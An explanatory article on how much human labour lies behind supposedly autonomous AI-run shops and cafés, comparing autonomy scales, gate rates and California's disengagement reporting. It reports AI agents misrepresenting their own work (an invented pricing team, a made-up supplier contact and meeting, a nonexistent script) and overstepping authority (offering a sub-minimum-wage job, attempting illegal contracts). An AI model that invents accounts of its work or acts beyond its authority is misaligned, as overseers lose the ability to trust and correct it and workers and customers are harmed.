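# Measuring how much human input lies behind supposedly autonomous AI businesses

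## What an AI-run business is and what counts as human input

An AI-run business is a venture, such as a shop, café or start-up, in which an AI agent makes decisions that would normally fall to a manager, such as what to sell, what to charge and whom to hire. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a web browser or a bank card. Since 2025, several companies and journalists have set up such businesses, and publicity has often presented them as running without people. For example, Good Morning America titled a report *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, but in it one of the shop's two founders said that the pair had signed the lease and explained the instructions to the agent. Whether the headline is wrong depends on what counts as running a shop.

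Most of the evidence comes from a handful of ventures. In Project Vend, Anthropic let its AI model Claude manage a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI systems behave when they run things. Andon Labs later opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by an agent named Luna, and Andon Café in Stockholm, managed by an agent named Mona. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed the start-up HurumoAI with AI agents. The AI Village is a public experiment in which several agents, each with its own computer, pursue goals that people set for them.

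People cite these ventures as early evidence on whether companies could run without anyone in control, so it matters how much human input they had. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has warned established firms about rivals that "basically have no humans in them at all" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His own ventures support that forecast only to the extent that people stayed out of them.

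People have long passed off human work as automatic. Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing Turk, which he first showed in the early 1770s, seemed to play by clockwork while a person hidden under the board moved the pieces. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* traces the practice from there to x.ai, whose "automated" assistant scheduled meetings while human trainers reviewed almost every incoming email, and to Amazon's Just Walk Out shops. The writer Astra Taylor coined the word "fauxtomation" for this in *The Automation Charade*, a 2018 essay for Logic magazine, according to Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks*. Taylor argues that the practice does harm because people credit machines with more work than the machines do, and so fail to value the workers behind them. Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie*, apply the word to many of today's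 advanced robots, including robots that work by themselves but have people "scuttling around after them" to make repairs. That wider use fits the AI-run businesses better than the Turk does, because Anthropic and Andon Labs have published a good deal about what their staff did, whereas Kempelen hid everything. Hidden labour, meaning human work that a venture's public account leaves out or attributes to the machine, is therefore a matter of degree, and an owner can disclose in a long report what the headlines omit.

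### How such a venture is built

An AI-run business is built around a general-purpose language model, which its owner usually rents rather than trains for the job. The owner is the person or company that sets up the business, pays for it and is legally responsible for it. People build scaffolding around the model, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and procedures that let it act as an agent. The business also includes money, accounts with banks and other services, and people who do what software cannot.

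The office shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* is the simplest case. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop. Under its written instructions, it owned a vending machine, was given a starting balance, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It could search the web, send emails, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It also had tools for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would have been too long for the model to process at once.

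In a typical order, an Anthropic employee asked for a product on Slack, and Claudius searched the web for a supplier, emailed a wholesaler and chose a price. Someone from Andon Labs then came to the office and put the goods in the fridge. People were also involved in a way that Claudius's instructions did not disclose. Its email tool could not send real emails, and the "wholesaler" it wrote to was Andon Labs.

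Andon Market has the same parts on a larger scale. The owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna can use a bank account, email, a phone system, the store's website and its social media. Petersson described the stores and cafés to Lichtenberg as systems of several agents, in which a lead agent acts as a kind of chief executive and the others handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

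Accounts are a less obvious constraint than money, since many services are designed for a human to log in. According to an Andon Labs passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a Swedish police website that did not require BankID, the electronic ID most Swedes use. When a service does require such proof of identity, a person has to step in, however good the model is.

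### Seven kinds of human input

Every language model depends on human labour before any business uses it. Rani and Williams (2026), in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, describe the workers who clean training data, write example answers and rank outputs, and they use the term "heteromation" for automated systems that depend on such labour. This work is real and often badly paid, but every business that rents the same model relies on it, so counting it would not help distinguish businesses that need little human help from those that need a lot. The work people do for a particular business does vary, and it falls into seven kinds.

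Human input starts with legal and financial set-up. Before Luna made any decision, people had chosen the trade, the city, the budget and the premises. Some of this work continues after opening. Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the store's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay.

Physical work is the easiest kind of human input to see. PBS's *The barista is human* (2026) found human baristas brewing and serving the coffee in Stockholm. According to Claudius's instructions, Andon Labs charged the office shop by the hour for physical labour but answered questions for free. The shop's books could therefore include a cost for stacking shelves but none for advice, although advice is more likely to change a decision.

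An approval gate is a point at which the agent cannot proceed until a person agrees. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that in the second phase of the office shop, staff withheld any means of payment from Claudius so that it would always check with a human before buying. Gates can also cover messages. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which draws on seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, includes an email that a human reviewer stopped. In it, an agent proposed to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on behalf of a customer who was pretending to have a million dollars.

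Unlike gates, rescues and corrections are unscheduled. During a vote on a name for a second agent, which was to be chief executive of the office shop, Claudius became confused and announced that an Anthropic employee had won the job itself. The people overseeing the project had to take back control. Sometimes the agent asks for help. One of Andon Labs' agents launched a "happy hour" in which everything cost a dollar, including a Tesla Cybertruck, then wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Both cases are interventions, meaning any human act that changes what the agent does after launch, whether or not the agent asked for it.

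Changes to prompts and tools are harder to count, because one edit affects every later decision. Between the two phases of the office shop, people gave Claudius newer models, software for tracking customers, and a permanent view of what each item had cost. They also made it follow procedures, such as researching a price and a delivery time before promising either. Anthropic rated these procedures among the most effective changes. Better prompts also helped curb its unwise discounts. If people had reversed each bad discount by hand, a log would show many interventions, whereas a new paragraph in the prompt counts as one, or as none if nobody logs edits. A fall in logged interventions may therefore mean that the agent needs less help, or that people have moved their help into the prompt.

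Customers and staff also steer the agent, often without any authority over it. One customer, an Anthropic employee, suggested that Claudius take pre-orders for specialised items, and Claudius then announced a "Custom Concierge" service. Much of the steering was mischievous, since customers enjoyed talking the agent into discounts. But Andon Labs found that reminders about profit, from its own employees or from well-meaning customers, helped keep its agents' priorities in balance. An owner who counts only their own team's input will miss this steering. The same action can also be both steering and rescue. When Claudius was about to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, another staff member pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such deals in the United States.

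The last kind of human input is choosing what to publish, which changes what outsiders know about the business but not the business itself. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an account of a year inside a robotics laboratory, describes a humanoid robot that finally took the cap off a bottle after months of failure. That success became one second of a demonstration video, which left out the failed attempts and the engineers who had guided the arm by hand. Written accounts of AI-run businesses can be selective in the same way. Andon Labs states that the conversations in its safety report may not be complete, for the sake of clarity. This is reasonable editing, but it means that readers cannot count interventions from the excerpts.

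### Deciding and carrying out

When an agent sets a café's menu, a barista who makes the drinks is carrying out the agent's decision, while a manager who removes a drink is overruling it. Both are human work and may take equally long, but only the manager reduces the agent's control over the business.

Andon Labs relies on this distinction when it describes its ventures. Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers", and Lichtenberg points out that this does not mean zero human bodies. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs drew the same distinction when she told Euronews (2026) that baristas work in front while "everything in the background is by an AI". Refuting the claim therefore requires evidence that people's judgement replaced the agent's, and the presence of baristas is not such evidence.

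One way to look for them is to ask whether the business would have acted differently if the person had just followed the agent's instructions. The answer is usually no for shelf-stacking and plainly yes for the reviewer who blocked the email to the university. A person who approves every purchase without scrutiny is harder to classify, because the agent still chooses the goods but the person could refuse them, and the agent may choose more cautiously if it has been told that purchases need approval.

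A person's job title doesn't determine whether their work counts as human input either. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Andon Labs had presented the baristas as people who carry out decisions, but in this case they corrected one. Police officials, who had no part in the experiment, sent back Mona's first sketch of the outdoor seating for revision. Willison objects to experiments that take up outsiders' time and argues that the operators should review any action that affects other people. This would spare people who never agreed to correct the agent, but the added approval steps would reduce its autonomy.

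### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy, as the word applies to these businesses, is the degree to which an agent works without human involvement, whereas capability is how well it works. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also separates autonomy from other qualities, listing it as one of five dimensions alongside interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. But it defines autonomy as the *capacity* to operate without external guidance, which can differ from how an agent has actually operated. An agent may be able to buy stock unaided while its owner insists on approving each order, or it may be allowed to buy stock freely despite being bad at it. Outsiders can, at least in principle, check what people actually did. They can only infer what the agent could have done alone, and that inference is shaky if nobody ever let it try.

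Profit is a poor guide to how much human input a business had, as the office shop shows. In the first phase, Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. These bad decisions were the agent's own, so they count towards its autonomy as much as good ones would. The shop did much better in the second phase, but it had new models, tools and procedures that people had supplied, and Anthropic still concluded that the agents needed "a great deal of human support". The rise in profit therefore doesn't show that the human share of the work fell. Poor results don't show that people stayed out of the work either. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its team.

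Public statements often shift between autonomy and capability. Petersson told Lichtenberg that he does not think humans could do much better than the vending-machine agent. Even if true, this describes the agent's capability and leaves open who approved the orders. In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna responded to sceptics who had asked for logs of human and AI decisions. Luna wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and turns to "the Board" when tools break or strategy is uncertain. It then set aside the question of whether it is fully autonomous and asked instead whether it "owns the outcomes". This second question is about responsibility, which legally rests with Andon Labs.

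The post usefully describes how work is supposed to flow, but it is a weak substitute for the logs. Andon Labs has caught its own agents inventing facts about how their work gets done. One agent claimed that a four-person pricing team reviewed its prices, and named all four people. Another described in detail a script that filled an Amazon cart and paused for a human to click the final button, though Andon Labs had given it no such tool. An agent's account can therefore overstate the human share, as with the invented pricing team, or understate it, as with the script, which credited software with work it had not done.

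## Scales and counts for grading autonomy

An owner can describe how autonomous an AI-run business is with a scale or a count. A scale sorts systems into levels by what people still have to do. A count records how often people stepped in, or for how long. Engineers developed both methods for machines such as remote-controlled robots and self-driving cars.

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described one of the earliest scales, with ten levels of automation, while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, a human makes every decision without help from the computer. At level 5, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human objects in time. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the human. The difference between levels 5 and 6 is easy to miss in accounts of AI-run businesses,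 because "a person reviews the orders" could describe either. At level 6, orders still go out while the owner is asleep, whereas at level 5 they wait for approval.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human driver has to watch the road at all times. From level 3 up, the system can do all of the driving for a sustained period, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). At levels 3 and 4, it can do so only within a bounded operating domain, such as certain streets or certain weather. The levels also specify the fallback, meaning who or what takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its domain. At level 3 a human must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the car must bring itself to a safe state, such as a controlled stop.

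Both ideas also apply to businesses. The operating domain of Anthropic's office shop was roughly "small goods that the staff of one office order on Slack". Its fallback was the staff, who had to take back control when the vote on a chief executive went wrong. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents that do chemistry, argues that a claim of autonomy is only meaningful relative to a stated domain. It also requires reliability, so an agent earns a level only if it reaches that level in at least a set share of its attempts. An agent that completes 90 of 100 orders alone and needs a person for the other ten would earn the higher level at a threshold of 85% but not at 95%, so a grade is hard to interpret unless the grader states the threshold too.

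### Five levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most useful scale for language-model agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the role that remains for the user. It treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. Its example uses the same model, tools and request at every level, and changes only the division of labour between user and agent. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

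At level 1, the user is an **operator** who plans the work. The agent helps with tasks such as suggesting search terms or summarising a document, and acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion. Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at this level.

At level 2, the user is a **collaborator**. The user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading and keeps the data analysis. The user can edit the agent's work directly and take over at any point, so the design needs a shared view of progress and a way to hand control back and forth.

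At level 3, the user is a **consultant**. The agent does most of the planning and execution, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences as it works. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but does not take over the work. The agent needs a way to collect detailed feedback, so an approve button is not enough.

At level 4, the user is an **approver**. The agent contacts them only when it is stuck, needs a password or other credential, or wants to take an action that requires consent. The user can specify those actions in advance. Feng and colleagues give the example of choosing a format for the final report. A level 3 agent might ask the user what the report should achieve, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

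The observer at level 5 can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. When the agent hits an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around.

This scale needs some adjustment before it can be used to grade a business. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In a shop, that could be the owner who told the agent to make a profit or the customer who asked for a drink. The user can also be another AI agent. Where a lead agent directs a purchasing agent, as in the systems Petersson described, the purchasing agent could be at level 4 with no human approver. A grade of human input should therefore count only people as users. It makes most sense to grade the role of the owner's team and to record steering by customers and outsiders separately.

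The top level is also very strict. Taken literally, level 5 excludes any agent whose owner can still message it or rewrite its prompt, even if they never do either. That would rule out almost any business whose owner wants to be able to correct it. A looser reading grades the role people actually played over a stated period, and gives level 5 where they only watched. This is suitable for measuring how much people contributed, but it doesn't show how much control they kept in reserve. Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies could certify an agent's maximum level after testing how much help it needs, but an owner may give much more help than the agent needs, or less.

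Even correctly assigned levels can exaggerate the difference between two systems. Some AI companies' safety policies treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that meets this criterion and a level 4 agent that doesn't because it needs a person's approval. They argue that the two pose similar risks if the level 4 agent lacks only one simple approval. Levels also don't measure how much work the person does, since someone who clicks "approve" once a month and someone who studies every order for an hour are both approvers.

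### From a single level to an autonomy profile

A single autonomy level can mislead readers because an agent may have different authority over different kinds of business decision. In the second phase of Anthropic's office shop, for example, the agent set prices by itself but had no means of payment. If the owner of such a shop reports level 5, readers will assume that the agent can spend money, but if the owner reports level 4, they may assume that a person approves the prices.

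The solution is to grade each function of the business separately, in an autonomy profile. The table shows one for an invented shop.

| Function | What people do | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Watch the prices but change none | 5 (observer) |
| Customer messages | Help when the agent reports a problem | 4 (approver) |
| Purchasing | Approve and pay for every order | 4 (approver) |
| Product range | Comment on the agent's plans | 3 (consultant) |
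| Bookkeeping | Share the work and correct the agent's entries | 2 (collaborator) |
| Tax returns | Do the work and ask the agent for drafts | 1 (operator) |
| Lease | Do everything | No agent involved |

The last row needs a grade for work that people do unaided. The older scales include one, but Feng and colleagues' scale starts with an agent that gives some help.

Averaging the grades would be misleading. The six numbers in the table average just over 3, which suggests that people act as consultants, but they do so only for the product range. The levels are also only a ranking. The step from operator to collaborator may not be as large as the step from approver to observer, so adding the levels up has no clear meaning.

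Laboratory automation offers a precedent for separate grades. Li and colleagues cite frameworks that distinguish the physical running of an experiment from data analysis, interpretation, decision-making and communication. But their scale gives each system a single grade from 1 to 4, based on the widest loop of action and feedback it can complete without a mandatory human decision. They place AutoLabs, which writes and corrects procedures for laboratory machines, at level 2 rather than level 3 because a person has to verify each procedure before the machines run it. That grade is fair for the system as a whole, but a profile of separate grades would also show that AutoLabs needs much less help to draft procedures than to run them.

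An owner can still make a profile look better than it should, for example by splitting marketing into a separate row for each social media site. This would add several high grades without changing the business. Graders can limit this by fixing the list of functions before they see the results and using the same list for every venture they compare.

A profile also doesn't show how often people are involved. Purchasing and customer messages both get a 4 in the table, but people act on every order and might help with a message twice a year. Telling the two apart requires counting how often people step in.

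### The gate rate

The simplest count is the gate rate, which is the number of mandatory approval gates divided by the number of consequential decisions. Li and colleagues, who call it the "mandatory human-intervention rate", write it as:

R_H = N_gate / N_decision

They propose it as a supplement to levels because two systems at the same level can depend on people to very different degrees. Monitoring, later inspection, emergency stops and setting initial constraints do not count as mandatory gates, as long as the agent could otherwise have continued.

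Suppose a shop's agent makes 200 consequential decisions in a month, and a person must approve 10 of them. The gate rate is 10/200, or 5%. The owner could truthfully say that the agent made 95% of its decisions without approval.

Now suppose the shop spent $10,000 that month and the 10 gated decisions account for $9,000 of it. People had to approve 90% of the money. This share is higher than the gate rate because the gates cover a few large orders, while most of the other decisions are small. Owners have good reason to put gates on their largest decisions, so a plain gate rate tends to understate how much of the business people control.

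Weighting by money misses many important decisions that cost nothing when the agent makes them. A price cut, a promise to a customer or a decision to dismiss an employee may matter more than a $500 order, yet each would have a weight of zero. Publishing both figures is therefore better than replacing one with the other.

The gate rate's bigger omission is rescues. Suppose people also stepped in on 15 decisions that had no gate, for example to cancel an absurd order or correct a false statement to a customer. The gate rate would stay at 5%, because the agent would have continued without these interventions. Counting every decision that a person either approved or rescued gives (10 + 15)/200, or 12.5%.

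Because the gate rate omits rescues, it falls to zero if the owner removes all 10 gates and then has to reverse 10 bad purchases, even though people are still overruling the agent and probably spending more time on it. Li and colleagues leave such cases out because they want to know whether an agent can complete its ordinary work without waiting for a person. A measure of how much people contributed has to count rescues as well.

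The denominator is also open to argument because the formula does not define a consequential decision. If 120 of the 200 decisions are price changes that the agent makes in four weekly batches, counting each batch as one decision reduces the total to 84 and raises the gate rate to about 12%, even though the agent and the owner have done exactly the same things. An owner who wants a low rate will therefore prefer to count every small change separately, which makes an agent that constantly adjusts prices look more autonomous than one that sets good prices and keeps them.

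Finally, the gate rate records that a person had to approve something but not what the person did. If the owner rejected four of the 10 orders, their judgement shaped what the shop sold. If they approved all 10 within seconds, they may have contributed almost nothing. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, where users may lose interest and stop checking. Counting refusals and changes would help to separate these cases, but an attentive owner may find nothing to refuse. The agent's code would not distinguish them either, since it can show where a gate is but not how people use it.

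### Hours and neglect time

Another option is to measure human hours, the time people spend on the business. This captures rescues as well as approvals, and gives more weight to help that takes longer. In the invented shop, if each of the 10 approvals takes three minutes and each of the 15 rescues takes 40 minutes, approvals take half an hour a month and rescues take 10 hours. Rescues would then be 60% of the interventions but about 95% of the time people spend on the agent's decisions.

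Hours are informative only if the owner separates deciding from carrying out. If staff also spend 80 hours stacking shelves, the total is 90.5 hours, of which only 10.5 involve human judgement about the agent's decisions. The total makes the agent look more dependent than it is, while the half hour of approvals alone makes it look almost independent. Even the 10.5 hours measure influence imperfectly, because a one-minute rescue that saves the business adds less to the count than a long meeting that changes nothing.

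Researchers who study how people work with robots have a related measure. Neglect tolerance, or neglect time, is how long a robot can work after a person's last command before its performance drops noticeably. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) pairs it with interaction effort, the time a person needs to spend with the robot each time. Together they give robot attention demand, the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up. The usual formula is:

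attention demand = interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect time)

If a shop's agent needs an hour of attention after every nine hours alone, its attention demand is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. One person could look after ten such shops if no two ever needed help at the same time. Researchers call this number the fan-out. *Plan or not* (2014) reports an experiment in which people supervised a robot in a search-and-rescue task while solving puzzles. The fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could plan and 1.66 when it could not. If fan-out is one divided by attention demand, the robot took up about 43% of a person's time with planning and 60% without it.

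Fan-out matters for claims about companies without people, because a business that needs two hours of help a week still needs someone to give it. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that a bill by the state senator Dave Cortese would limit fan-out for driverless cars by capping the number of vehicles that one remote operator may watch over. Cortese argues that when a car has no driver, the remote operator is the closest person to it.

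Neglect time depends on the situation as well as the agent. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) lists these influences: the robot's level of autonomy, the complexity of the situation, and the history of earlier interaction and neglect. An agent might run a snack shop unaided for an uneventful month but need help within an hour when a supplier fails. A long neglect time is not always desirable. *Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions* (2017) points out that medical professionals may prefer a less independent agent.

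Neglect time is also hard to measure properly in practice, because someone has to leave the agent alone and watch its performance fall, and an owner with money at stake will often step in before that happens. The average gap between interventions is easy to calculate from a log, but it is a different quantity. It will be shorter than the neglect time if staff are cautious, and may be much longer if nobody is checking, because a shop can lose money for weeks before anyone notices.

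### What happened when California counted takeovers

Few AI-run businesses have published counts of interventions, so there is little direct evidence of what happens when outsiders start to compare these counts. Self-driving cars provide a close parallel. In 2014, California began requiring companies that test such cars on its public roads to report all "disengagements" annually, along with the miles driven. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition, under which a disengagement occurred when the autonomous mode switched off because the technology had failed, or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. Dividing miles by disengagements gives a figure like the average gap between interventions in a business.

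The definition left a lot to the companies' judgment. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) notes that the rule did not specify what "immediate" control or "safe operation" meant. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) reports that Apple's cars had one disengagement every 1.1 miles when all disengagements were counted, but one every 2,005 miles under a new threshold that kept only "important" ones. The new threshold alone increased the miles per disengagement about 1,800-fold.

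Apple disclosed the change in a letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), saying that it expected its future reports to focus on important disengagements. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage for safety more frequently by design* quotes the letter, but press coverage of the figures did not always include this explanation. Fortune (2021) reported that Apple's cars had gone about one mile per disengagement in 2018, 118 miles in 2019 and 145 miles in 2020, and took the most recent rise as a sign that the technology had improved. The technology may have improved, but the new way of counting probably explains much of the far larger rise between 2018 and 2019.

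The count also depended on the drivers. In the 2022 and 2023 reports, the U.S. Department of Transportation found that the human driver had initiated 86% of disengagements on average, in some cases purely out of caution. A company with nervous drivers would look worse than one with relaxed drivers and identical cars. Test conditions also mattered. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued that the reports led companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places to keep the numbers down, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Cruise was one of the companies being compared, but his point follows from counting a mile on an empty road the same as a mile in a busy city.

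California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but companies and journalists have used them to measure progress. Waymo (2019), for example, announced in a post that its rate had halved to 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles. But it later said that the measure "does not provide relevant insights", according to the law firm Fenwick.

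The clearest case of distortion comes from Starsky Robotics, which was developing self-driving trucks. The company recounts on HackerNoon that it displayed its miles per disengagement on a large status board, and managers told staff that the figure was important to investors. The number improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer rode along in the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had stopped taking over unless the truck was threatening other traffic, and thought this was doing the company a favour. Nobody had falsified a record, but the count was distorted because the person who decided when to intervene knew what the company hoped to see.

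This could easily happen in an AI-run business. The people who rescue the agent are usually the owner's own staff, and they know that a story about an autonomous shop is worth more if they stay out of it. They could let a bad order through because it is cheap, or describe a rescue as routine maintenance. The owner could also restrict the agent to goods that rarely cause trouble, the equivalent of driving on empty roads. Each of these would lower the intervention count without making the agent better at working alone.

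Another problem was that the reports covered only testing. Once a company had a permit to deploy its cars, it no longer had to report disengagements, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that companies then stopped doing so. The public could no longer see the count just as the cars began to carry paying passengers. The same could happen with an AI-run business if its owner logs every intervention during a trial and stops after the launch.

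California dropped disengagement reports altogether in the regulations it adopted in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and that stakeholders had asked for a narrower measure to avoid the burden of reporting routine events. Companies now have to report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, but not when the driver does so as a precaution. They also have to report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it, and this duty continues after deployment.

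The new rules may well be an improvement for safety regulation. When a cautious driver takes over from a car that would have coped, the regulator learns little about how dangerous the car is. But precautionary takeovers are still human input, so the narrower count is a worse measure of how much people contribute. Disengagement reports were used for both purposes. The owner of an AI-run business can serve both by logging every intervention, including unnecessary ones, and marking those that prevented a serious error. Apple's two figures were more informative together than either would have been alone, because readers could see how much of the difference came from the counting rule.

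## What people did in Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's reports on its office shop, from June and December 2025, describe people working on it throughout, although Lichtenberg describes the shop's premise as letting an AI agent run a business "entirely on its own, with no human input". The reports don't include a count of interventions like the one California required from car companies, but they have enough detail to separate most of what Claudius decided from what people did.

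### The first phase

The first phase lasted about a month, from 13 March to 17 April 2025 according to *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), a retelling in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic, Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product, and how to answer customers.

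Customers' advice sometimes had no lasting effect on how Claudius ran the shop. One customer pointed out that it was charging $3 for Coke Zero when a staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free, but Claudius kept charging for it. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

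Andon Labs had more influence, because its staff secretly played the wholesaler and received every supplier order. Vedomosti reports that they did this out of caution, and that Claudius tried several times to make deals that would have been illegal in the United States. However, Anthropic's clearest published examples of such attempts come from the second phase, so the newspaper may have merged the two phases.

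A wholesaler quotes prices, reports what is available and can turn down an order, so it does more than carry out instructions. Anthropic doesn't explain how Andon Labs decided what to reply as the wholesaler. If its staff passed on real shops' prices and bought whatever Claudius asked for, they were carrying out Claudius's decisions, but if they ignored an absurd order or suggested a substitute, they were making some of the decisions themselves.

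Anthropic's write-up leaves out other human input. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Somebody presumably noticed and corrected this, but Anthropic doesn't say who or how.

An episode from the first phase shows that people can intervene without achieving much. On 31 March, Claudius said it had discussed restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried many times to email the company's security staff. It returned to normal only after inventing a meeting in which security explained that it was all an April Fool's joke. A log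 of interventions would include both corrections, although neither clearly ended the episode and Anthropic does not know what did.

After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that AI "middle-managers" were plausibly on the horizon, and described the experiment as one in which an AI system told people what to order and stock. This conclusion is more modest than a claim of "no human input" because it allows for people above the manager as well as below it.

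### The second phase

In the second phase, Claudius could compare suppliers in a web browser but had no means of payment, so a person had to pay for every purchase (a gate rate of 100%). Anthropic mentions no such requirement for setting prices or replying to customers.

CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* gives a similar account. It describes human oversight as limited, but reports that people reviewed purchase requests, stepped in when Claudius got stuck and did the physical work. This is weak confirmation because the main interviewee, Logan Graham, leads the Anthropic team that ran the experiment. Nobody has published how often the reviewers refused a purchase, so it isn't clear whether they shaped what the shop sold or approved nearly everything.

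According to Andon Labs' August 2025 report on seven vending machines, staff could read almost every customer conversation and handled refunds by hand. Anthropic doesn't mention either kind of work. The report doesn't identify the offices, but some of its examples probably come from Project Vend, because they involve a business called "Vendings and Stuff", the name Claudius chose for Anthropic's shop.

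In one incident in that report, customers were asking for refunds and the Andon Labs team did not respond for a while. The AI chief executive then wrote pages of capital letters about a "payment apocalypse", along with many useless notes and tasks. In one entry, it put the wait at more than 30 minutes. This is the closest thing to a measurement of neglect time in the published record. It is only one incident, and the agent's figure may be wrong, but it suggests that the shop could not go long without a person when customers wanted refunds.

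The chief executive, which the staff named Seymour Cash, was a second agent running on the same model as Claudius. It set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's financial requests. The decision to install Seymour was human input, but its approvals were not. Anthropic reports that Seymour denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the number of refunds tripled. If people handled those refunds by hand, the AI manager added to their work.

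Anthropic could therefore count approvals. It gave figures for the AI manager's decisions but not for the purchases its human reviewers approved or refused.

Anthropic says its agents needed a "great deal of human support" of two kinds: physical work, such as delivering goods and stacking shelves, and getting the agents out of trouble with customers. In one case, an employee reported thefts from the fridge, and Claudius tried to hire that employee as its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

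Colleagues stopped this offer and the onion contract by speaking up in the chat. They were not working at an approval gate, and a check on purchases might not have caught a promise of wages. After the vote on the chief executive's name, advice was not enough, and the overseers had to take control back from what Anthropic calls an "imposter CEO". Claudius had believed an employee's unsupported claim about how a whole part of the company had voted. The overseers had already chosen Seymour for the job, so Claudius was only supposed to settle its name.

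The table sets out the division of work across both phases.

| Function | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Product range | Chose what to stock | Asked for products and suggested new services |
| Suppliers | Searched for them online | Played the wholesaler in phase one |
| Purchases | Chose the goods and requested them | Handled the orders in phase one and checked every purchase in phase two |
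| Prices | Set them | Wrote a procedure for setting them in phase two |
| Refunds | Authorised them | Handled them by hand, at least at some machines |
| Stocking | Asked for it | Did all of it |
| Disputes | Dealt with customers on Slack | Stepped in when the agents got into trouble |
| Prompts and tools | Kept their own notes | Wrote and revised the instructions, and built the tools |

### Prompts and tools as unrecorded input

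Revising prompts and tools was probably the most influential work people did in the second phase. In June, Anthropic had attributed many of Claudius's mistakes to a lack of scaffolding and suggested stronger prompts, better search and software for tracking customers, all of which people had supplied by December.

People made many of the changes in response to particular failures. Customers had cheated Claudius, so people gave it a tool for collecting payment before it ordered. Seymour and Claudius sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", and Anthropic curbed this with what it calls more aggressive prompting. In the first phase, Claudius had not reliably learned from its own mistakes, as the discount codes showed. People did much of this work for it by finding out what had gone wrong and changing the set-up so that it would happen less often.

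The procedure for quoting prices and delivery times makes it hard to separate the agent's decisions from the owner's. Claudius chose each price, but people had chosen the method, which tended to produce higher prices and longer waits. The procedure counts as human judgement because the shop would have charged different prices without it, even if nobody changed an individual price afterwards.

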